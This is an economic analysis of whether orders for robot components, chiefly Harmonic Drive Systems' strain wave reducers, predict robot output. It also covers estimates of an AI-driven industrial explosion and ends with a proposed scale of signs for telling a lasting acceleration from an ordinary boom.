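The second boom in reducer orders was larger than the first. Orders in July to September 2021 were almost eight times as high as at the low of early 2019, and more than four times as high as a year earlier. Harmonic Drive Systems (2021) attributed the surge to companies reviving automation projects they had halted during the pandemic, and to investment by chip makers. It decided to spend about 6.5 billion yen on new production lines between March and August 2022.

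Robot shipments recovered before most of the reducer orders arrived. Members of the Japan Robot Association shipped robots worth 214 billion yen in January to March 2021, and their shipments a year later were only 2.6 percent higher, according to the association. Reducer orders rose by a further 66 percent over the two quarters after March 2021. An analyst who took the surge in orders as a sign of further rapid growth in robot output would have been wrong again.

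Harmonic Drive Systems' orders had already fallen 39 percent from their peak by January to March 2022, as the company was beginning to install the new lines. They weakened further over the following year, which the company attributed partly to heavy advance ordering the year before and partly to slower investment by Chinese manufacturers and makers of the most advanced chips. Its mention of advance ordering is its clearest acknowledgement that orders had exceeded the number of reducers customers needed at the time.

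Japanese robot production continued to grow for several quarters. It first fell below its year-earlier level in April to June 2023, when it was down 8.8 percent, according to the manufacturing equipment magazine Seisanzai Japan (2023). The magazine later reported a 25 percent decline for January to March 2024, the largest in ten years (*Japan’s industrial robot production in Q1 2024, biggest drop in 10 years*, 2024).

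### How long was the lead?

Whether component orders led earlier robot cycles depends on how an analyst dates the turning points. One method takes the highest or lowest quarter. Another takes the first quarter in which the figure is lower than a year before, for a peak, or higher, for a trough. Comparing with a year before avoids a seasonal distortion, because Japanese customers buy unusually many robots from January to March. The table applies both methods. It measures robot output by shipments for the first peak and trough, and mostly by production after that.

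| Turning point | Highest or lowest quarter of reducer orders | Highest or lowest quarter of robot output | Lead | Lead by change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 2018 | January–March 2018 | January–March 2018 | None | 3 quarters |
| Trough of 2019 | January–March 2019 | April–June 2019, or during the pandemic | At least 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
| Peak of 2021–2022 | July–September 2021 | July–September 2022 or the next quarter | 4 or 5 quarters | At most 4 quarters |

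Reducer orders turned with or before robot output in these three cases, and the lead ranged from zero to more than a year. An observer who saw orders fall could have expected robot output to weaken eventually, but would not have known whether the decline would start the next quarter or the next year.

The four-quarter lead at the trough is especially doubtful. Reducer orders first exceeded their year-earlier level in October to December 2019, and robot production did so a year later. The pandemic began in between and probably delayed the recovery in robot production. Reducer orders also stayed near 5 billion yen a quarter until September 2020, less than a third of their 2018 peak. They jumped by 48 percent in October to December 2020, the same quarter that robot production began to grow again, so by that measure orders did not lead production.

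Reducer orders also gave false signals. They fell 19 percent in July to September 2017 and then recovered to a new high. An analyst could have ignored that drop by waiting for two quarterly declines in a row, but this rule would have failed in 2016, when orders fell in both the second and third quarters, by 14 percent in total, just before they tripled.

A stricter rule, requiring a fall of at least 20 percent over two quarters, would have flagged both later slumps and avoided the two false alarms. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the data, because many thresholds fit two slumps equally well, and there is no way to tell from the record which will work next time.

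### Robot orders were a steadier guide

Finished-robot orders turned later than reducer orders in both slumps, but they predicted output much better. Orders to the association's members were lower than a year earlier from the last quarter of 2022 onwards, two quarters before production fell.

In the association's figures for manipulating robots, which exclude component-mounting machines, quarterly orders fell by 38 percent between the start and the end of 2023. Production fell by a similar 34 percent to its low in January to March 2024, one quarter after orders reached theirs.

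Robot orders were also an early signal of the recovery. In Japan Robot Association figures, orders for manipulating robots rose above their year-earlier level in July to September 2024, and production did the same two quarters later. Robot makers were still using up old stocks of reducers at that time and would not finish for at least another year, so reducer orders were a late signal of the recovery.

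### Machine tools and other machinery

Machine tool orders also gave earlier signals of downturns than of recoveries in the American data that Anderson, Fine and colleagues studied.

General machinery orders might have been as useful as reducer orders in 2018. 廣野 and 小林 (2019) find in *2019年1月機械受注*, a Daiwa Institute of Research analysis, that Japanese manufacturers' orders for machinery were firm until mid-2018 and then declined, close to when reducer orders collapsed. Foreign orders for Japanese machinery had been trending down since about mid-2017, when reducer orders were still near their peak. But such broad figures are noisy, as foreign orders fell 18 percent in January 2019 alone.

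The chip industry had its own effect on demand for both reducers and robots. According to the Japan Robot Association, its members shipped 36 percent fewer robots for chip factories in July to September 2019 than a year earlier, while their total robot shipments fell 11 percent. Because chip equipment also contains strain wave reducers, a chip slump can lower reducer orders directly as well as through robots. Orders for chip equipment would help to separate these effects. But the equipment makers' book-to-bill ratio has the same weakness as Harmonic Drive Systems' ratio, since both rise when customers order ahead of their needs.

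### From factory arms to humanoids

Two booms at one Japanese company are weak evidence of how far component orders will lead humanoid output. In 2017 and 2021, most of its robot customers were established makers of factory arms, which can wait for firm orders before buying parts. Humanoid companies often buy parts before they have firm orders, so their purchases could come much longer before output, or lead to no output at all if investors withdraw or a design fails.

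Humanoid shipments have grown every year since the market became large enough to track, so there is no peak or trough that could show whether component orders turn first. If reducer orders and humanoid output both rose from almost nothing, they would be highly correlated at nearly any lead an analyst chose, so the correlation would not show which moves first.

The tendency to order too much during a shortage is more likely to carry over to humanoids, because it does not depend on the type of robot. After 2018, reducer orders fell five times as much as robot shipments, but that ratio is not a basis for scaling down a rise in humanoid orders, because humanoid output itself has multiplied within a year. Japanese robot output did not do so in either boom.

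## Telling a lasting acceleration from an ordinary boom

From early 2019 to the summer of 2021, reducer orders at Harmonic Drive Systems doubled about every ten months on average, then fell. An industrial explosion might begin at a similar pace, so fast growth in component orders isn't enough to identify one. An explosion would differ from an ordinary boom in how long the growth lasted and whether people or machines did the work.

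### Estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Economy-wide definitions of explosive growth are of little use for a single industry. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year today, a tenfold increase would bring growth to 30 percent, a doubling every two years and eight months. China's output of industrial robots has recently grown at almost exactly that pace in an ordinary market.

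*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, estimates doubling times for robots. It assumes that AI can direct physical work cheaply and that machines can do all of it. One of its two calculations compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). If everything they made were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and settle on roughly a year or less.

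The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average person's productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years, because the robot's price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made it. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, but the number of factories has to double in one, that part of the cost rises tenfold. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might halve the total cost, which brings the estimate back to about a year. They trust this method less than the first. Their overall conclusion varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years in the appendix.

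Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the number initially doubled every year and three doublings were needed, it would grow eightfold over three years before the doubling time fell to six months. This speedup would be a distinctive sign of a lasting acceleration, but it would come too late to be an early one.

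Both calculations assume that all output goes into making more robots and machines. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson acknowledges that only about 20 percent of output is reinvested today, and that doubling would take five times as long at that rate. A one-year doubling time would become five years, only a little shorter than the six years the world's stock of robots last took to double.

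On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objects that robot factories also need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar once demand jumped. *The Industrial Explosion* answers that industry has always got around such shortages by finding substitutes, using less and improving mining. That is true over decades, but a one-year doubling time would leave much less room to adjust. Another reader points out that a solar panel must first generate the energy needed to make the next one, which takes about a year with current technology. An economy powered only by such panels could not double in less than about eight months. A third reader replies that some living plants copy themselves within days, but this only suggests that future panels could be faster.

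### An estimate from input-output tables

Binder (2026) also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year in the AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures on the buildings and machines each one needs. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that production methods otherwise stay the same. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if it reinvests everything.

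Suppose a single industry has $100 of machines that produce $90 of goods a year. Of that, $20 goes into materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines, leaving $60 that can become new machines. If the owners reinvest it continuously, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in 14 months.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the main obstacles one by one. These figures assume that plants run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance:

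| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to become productive and buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

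Consumption matters most, and the cost of robots matters surprisingly little. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the economy would still double in about 18 months before the later obstacles.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong raised two objections that bear on robots. One is that advanced chips will be the bottleneck, since their makers depend on complex equipment with long delivery times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, but he admits that he has not studied them in detail and that a larger sector in his tables could hide a bottleneck. The objection therefore stands until someone analyzes chips separately from that sector.

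The other reader asks who would buy all these goods. According to the replies, rival countries or companies could keep building to outproduce each other. The estimate therefore depends on politics as much as engineering, because without such a race owners might prefer to consume more.

In his essay, Binder also argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, the workers they freed could take over the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But those workers would need the right skills and would have to live near the work, so labour could run short sooner.

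In his introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo says he thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right. We can't use the tables to predict when AI will be able to do all physical work, or whether governments will allow it to. On the political question, Binder replies that countries that refused the robots would fall behind those that accepted them. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine counterarguments in 2023, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and put the odds at about even.

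In component data, the opening phase of a lasting acceleration would look like an ordinary investment boom. Even after full automation, the economy would not double in the first year. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production takes roughly four years to double, then half as long to double again. The first doubling is slow because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Robot output would grow much faster because it starts from a tiny base. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first and thinks factories may hire more people.

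### Surges that relied on human workers

Ordinary factories have also grown this fast. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complex product, and compared the yearly growth factor before and after the surge. A factor of 2 means output doubles in a year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
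|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

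Denain and Rivière put the usual acceleration at 1.4 to 2.2 times, which fits four of the six cases. Rubber is far above that range because the industry started from almost nothing, and drones are below it. Human workers doubled the output of three of the products in well under a year, faster than Binder's automated economy would. Production of military vehicles fell sharply as soon as the demand ended.

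Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots suddenly became far more useful, a similar acceleration would give mature types such as robotic arms a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. This range overlaps with the estimates for self-reproducing factories, even though Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers remain in charge throughout.

Output could not rise immediately, because companies would first have to build plants. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can be quicker. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

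Labour would not be a serious obstacle either. To make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 total, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These figures exclude the people who make the parts, but they show that humanoid output could grow several hundredfold with hardly any help from robots.

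Building times could eventually help distinguish a lasting acceleration from an ordinary boom. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that once a factory takes as long to build as the economy takes to double, construction time largely determines the growth rate. Binder thinks robot crews could finish large plants in three to six months. But human crews built Tesla's Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is within that range, so only a series of plants finished in about three months would clearly point to a new way of building.

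### How long a change in growth takes to show

Suppose robot output has been doubling every 36 months and suddenly starts doubling every 12. Monthly growth in the natural logarithm of output (ln 2 divided by the doubling time) rises from 0.0193 to 0.0578, so log output moves a further 0.0385 above its old trend each month. Random variation hides this at first. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.10, output in a typical month is about 10 percent above or below the trend.

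An analyst who waits for a gap of two standard deviations can expect to wait:

months = 2 × noise ÷ 0.0385

An analyst would need 5.2 months to notice a change in robot output and 10.4 months to notice one in a component series with noise of 0.20. Even if the component series turned three months before robot output, the analyst would notice its change 7.4 months after robot output turned, more than two months later than from the robot count itself.

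Averaging data series for several components can recover the signal. If their random errors are independent, the noise of the average falls with the square root of the number of series, so an average of four has half the noise of one. If the errors tend to move together, averaging helps much less.

| Series | Noise | Wait after the series turns | Wait after robot output turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot output | 0.10 | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |
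| One component | 0.20 | 10.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Average of two independent components | 0.14 | 7.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Average of four independent components | 0.10 | 5.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Average of four components with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.16 | 8.2 months | 5.2 months |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four components does no better than using the robot count. Errors in reducer, motor and controller orders are probably correlated, because restocking and tariff threats affect all of these parts at once. Averaging a component bought mainly by makers of heavy arms with one bought mainly by humanoid makers should help more than averaging two kinds of reducer from the same supplier.

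The example assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, that growth changes overnight and by the same amount in every series, that errors in one month do not affect the next, and that all the figures are published at once. It also compares only the latest month with the trend. If the analyst knew when the change began and combined all the months since, giving later ones more weight, they would need about four months of data for the robot count and about seven for the single component. Because the component leads by three months, both would give the signal at the same time. Part of the component's disadvantage therefore comes from the simple rule of using only the latest month, but the analyst wouldn't normally know when the change began.

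Noise of 0.20 is realistic for component orders. Quarterly orders at Harmonic Drive Systems varied by about 0.12 around their average during the boom from January 2017 to March 2018, which corresponds to about 0.2 for single months. China's monthly robot count seems steadier than the example assumes, because its published growth rates for five months of 2026 suggest noise of about 0.05 or slightly less. At 0.05, the robot count would reveal the change in 2.6 months, and even four independent component series would reveal it only slightly sooner.

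A threshold of two standard deviations also produces false alarms. Chance alone pushes a series above it in about 2.3 percent of months, so an analyst who checked one series every month for three years would have a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for two such months in a row cuts the risk to about 2 percent but delays detection by roughly a month.

The larger problem is that a real change in growth may not last, and no statistical threshold solves this. The test would have correctly detected the reducer booms of 2017 and 2021, but both ended in a slump.

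### Measuring what robots contribute

Parts counts don't show whether anyone uses the finished robots, and few of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications. A humanoid that greets visitors can contain the same reducers as one that assembles reducers, but only the second helps to make more robots. Parts counts also don't measure how much human work went into the parts, or into the factories and machines that made them.

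**Labour hours per reducer** would directly measure how much growth in output depends on human work. If reducer output doubled and the makers needed twice as many hours of human work, people would still be limiting growth. If total hours stayed flat, hours per reducer would have halved. An outsider could estimate the figure for any company that publishes its workforce and unit output, though it would also fall if the company bought in more finished parts.

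Reducers suit this measure better than finished humanoids because their makers already produce in volume. Denain and Rivière's staffing figures imply 8 to 24 hours of factory work per humanoid at 10 million a year, if each person works 2,000 hours a year. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid factory, so each robot would take about 170 hours if the factory made 6,000 a year, 60 percent of its target. Larger plants could therefore cut hours per humanoid by a factor of 7 to 20 without any robots on the assembly line.

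Ordinary learning lowers the hours too. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs in hardware industries fall by 24 to 50 percent each time production doubles. If hours behave like costs, a fall of a quarter with each doubling of reducer output would be normal. Even a fall of half would not prove that robots had replaced people, although a continued fall at that rate would be unusual.

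**Orders for gear-grinding machines**, which finish gear teeth to the exact shape, would show whether reducer makers expect growth to last. Suppose the makers have 100 machines and replace a tenth of them every year. To expand by 20 percent, they order 30 machines, 10 to replace old ones and 20 to grow. If they expand by only 10 percent the next year, they order 24, 12 to replace old ones and 12 to grow. Machine orders fall by a fifth while reducer output is still rising, so a drop in orders can be an early sign that a boom is slowing. If growth were self-reinforcing, orders would keep rising as fast as reducer output.

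In the fastest-growing economy in Binder's tables, machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent today, while robots make up only 1.4 percent. An economy that was beginning to reproduce itself would therefore shift heavily towards machines of all kinds. A robot boom without that shift would look more like the rise of a new consumer product.

Trade figures for these machines are reported under Harmonized System subheading 8461.40, which covers gear-cutting, gear-grinding and gear-finishing machines. The figures include machines bought by makers of car transmissions and exclude machines sold domestically. Machine orders also wouldn't reflect production of reducers made in other ways, such as those with Schaeffler's pressed gears.

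**The share of robots and parts going to robot makers' own plants** would be the closest measure of robots making robots. The nearest figure from the International Federation of Robotics is for the metal and machinery industry, whose installations in China grew much faster than average in 2025. That category covers much more than reducer and robot plants, so a boom in any kind of machinery would raise it. Sales figures may also miss robots that a company builds and keeps, so it would be useful to survey robot makers on how many of their own robots they use, for how many hours and for which tasks.

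Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a broader measure of human labour, the "network-adjusted" capital share. This is the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100, of which the maker pays $30 to its workers, $20 to its owners and $50 to suppliers. If the suppliers' $50 ultimately splits equally between labour and capital, capital receives $45 in total, so the share is 45 percent. At 100 percent, production would need no human labour.

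In the update of 1 July 2026, this share was flat or slightly falling for electronics, and the highest value in any industry was flat and below its earlier peak. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Of its 12 indicators, two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators, the overall capital share and the share of software and research in companies' assets, both continued long upward trends.

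The capital share measures money rather than work, so it can mislead during shortages. If a reducer sells for $200 and half of that pays for labour, a price increase to $300 with the same labour cost raises the capital share from 50 to 67 percent without replacing any workers. A rising capital share would be most convincing alongside falling labour hours and stable prices.

### A proposed scale of signs

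The following scale is an untested proposal based on this evidence. Each grade requires the signs of the grades before it, except where human labour stops growing in step with output.

| Grade | Parts, machines and robots | Human labour and use of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary upswing | One component or supplier grows unusually fast for less than a year | No clear change |
| 2. Broad boom | Reducers, servo motors and controllers for robots all double within 18 months, and robot output follows | Factories hire people roughly in step with output |
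| 3. Lasting expansion | Fast growth continues for more than three years, and orders for gear-making machines keep rising | Most new robots do regular paid work, but total human hours still rise |
| 4. Possible feedback | Robot and component plants take a growing share of new robots | Hours per reducer fall by more than a third with each doubling of output, at several makers |
| 5. Probable self-reinforcing growth | Robots, parts and the machines that make them double at least twice more, each time within about a year | Total human hours across these industries stay flat or fall, and surveys confirm that robots do the missing work |

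The three-year limit in grade 3 is based on orders at Harmonic Drive Systems, which rose for up to ten quarters before the slump of 2021 and 2022. The limit of a third in grade 4 is a judgement. It is higher than the slower rates of ordinary learning but not the fastest, so grade 4 also requires that robots are being installed in the plants.

On this scale, the surge in China's reducer output in early 2026 belongs in grade 1, because industrial robot output did not follow. Humanoid shipments grew fast enough for grade 2, but most of the evidence about their components comes from single suppliers, and few of the robots were doing regular work.

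The scale reacts slowly by design. If Binder is right that factories would hire more people at first, a real industrial explosion could be rated grade 2 or 3 for its first few years. Detecting it sooner would mean acting on weaker evidence and accepting more false alarms. Surveys of robots at work in reducer and machine plants would probably speed up detection the most, because they could reveal the feedback while its effect on total output was still small.
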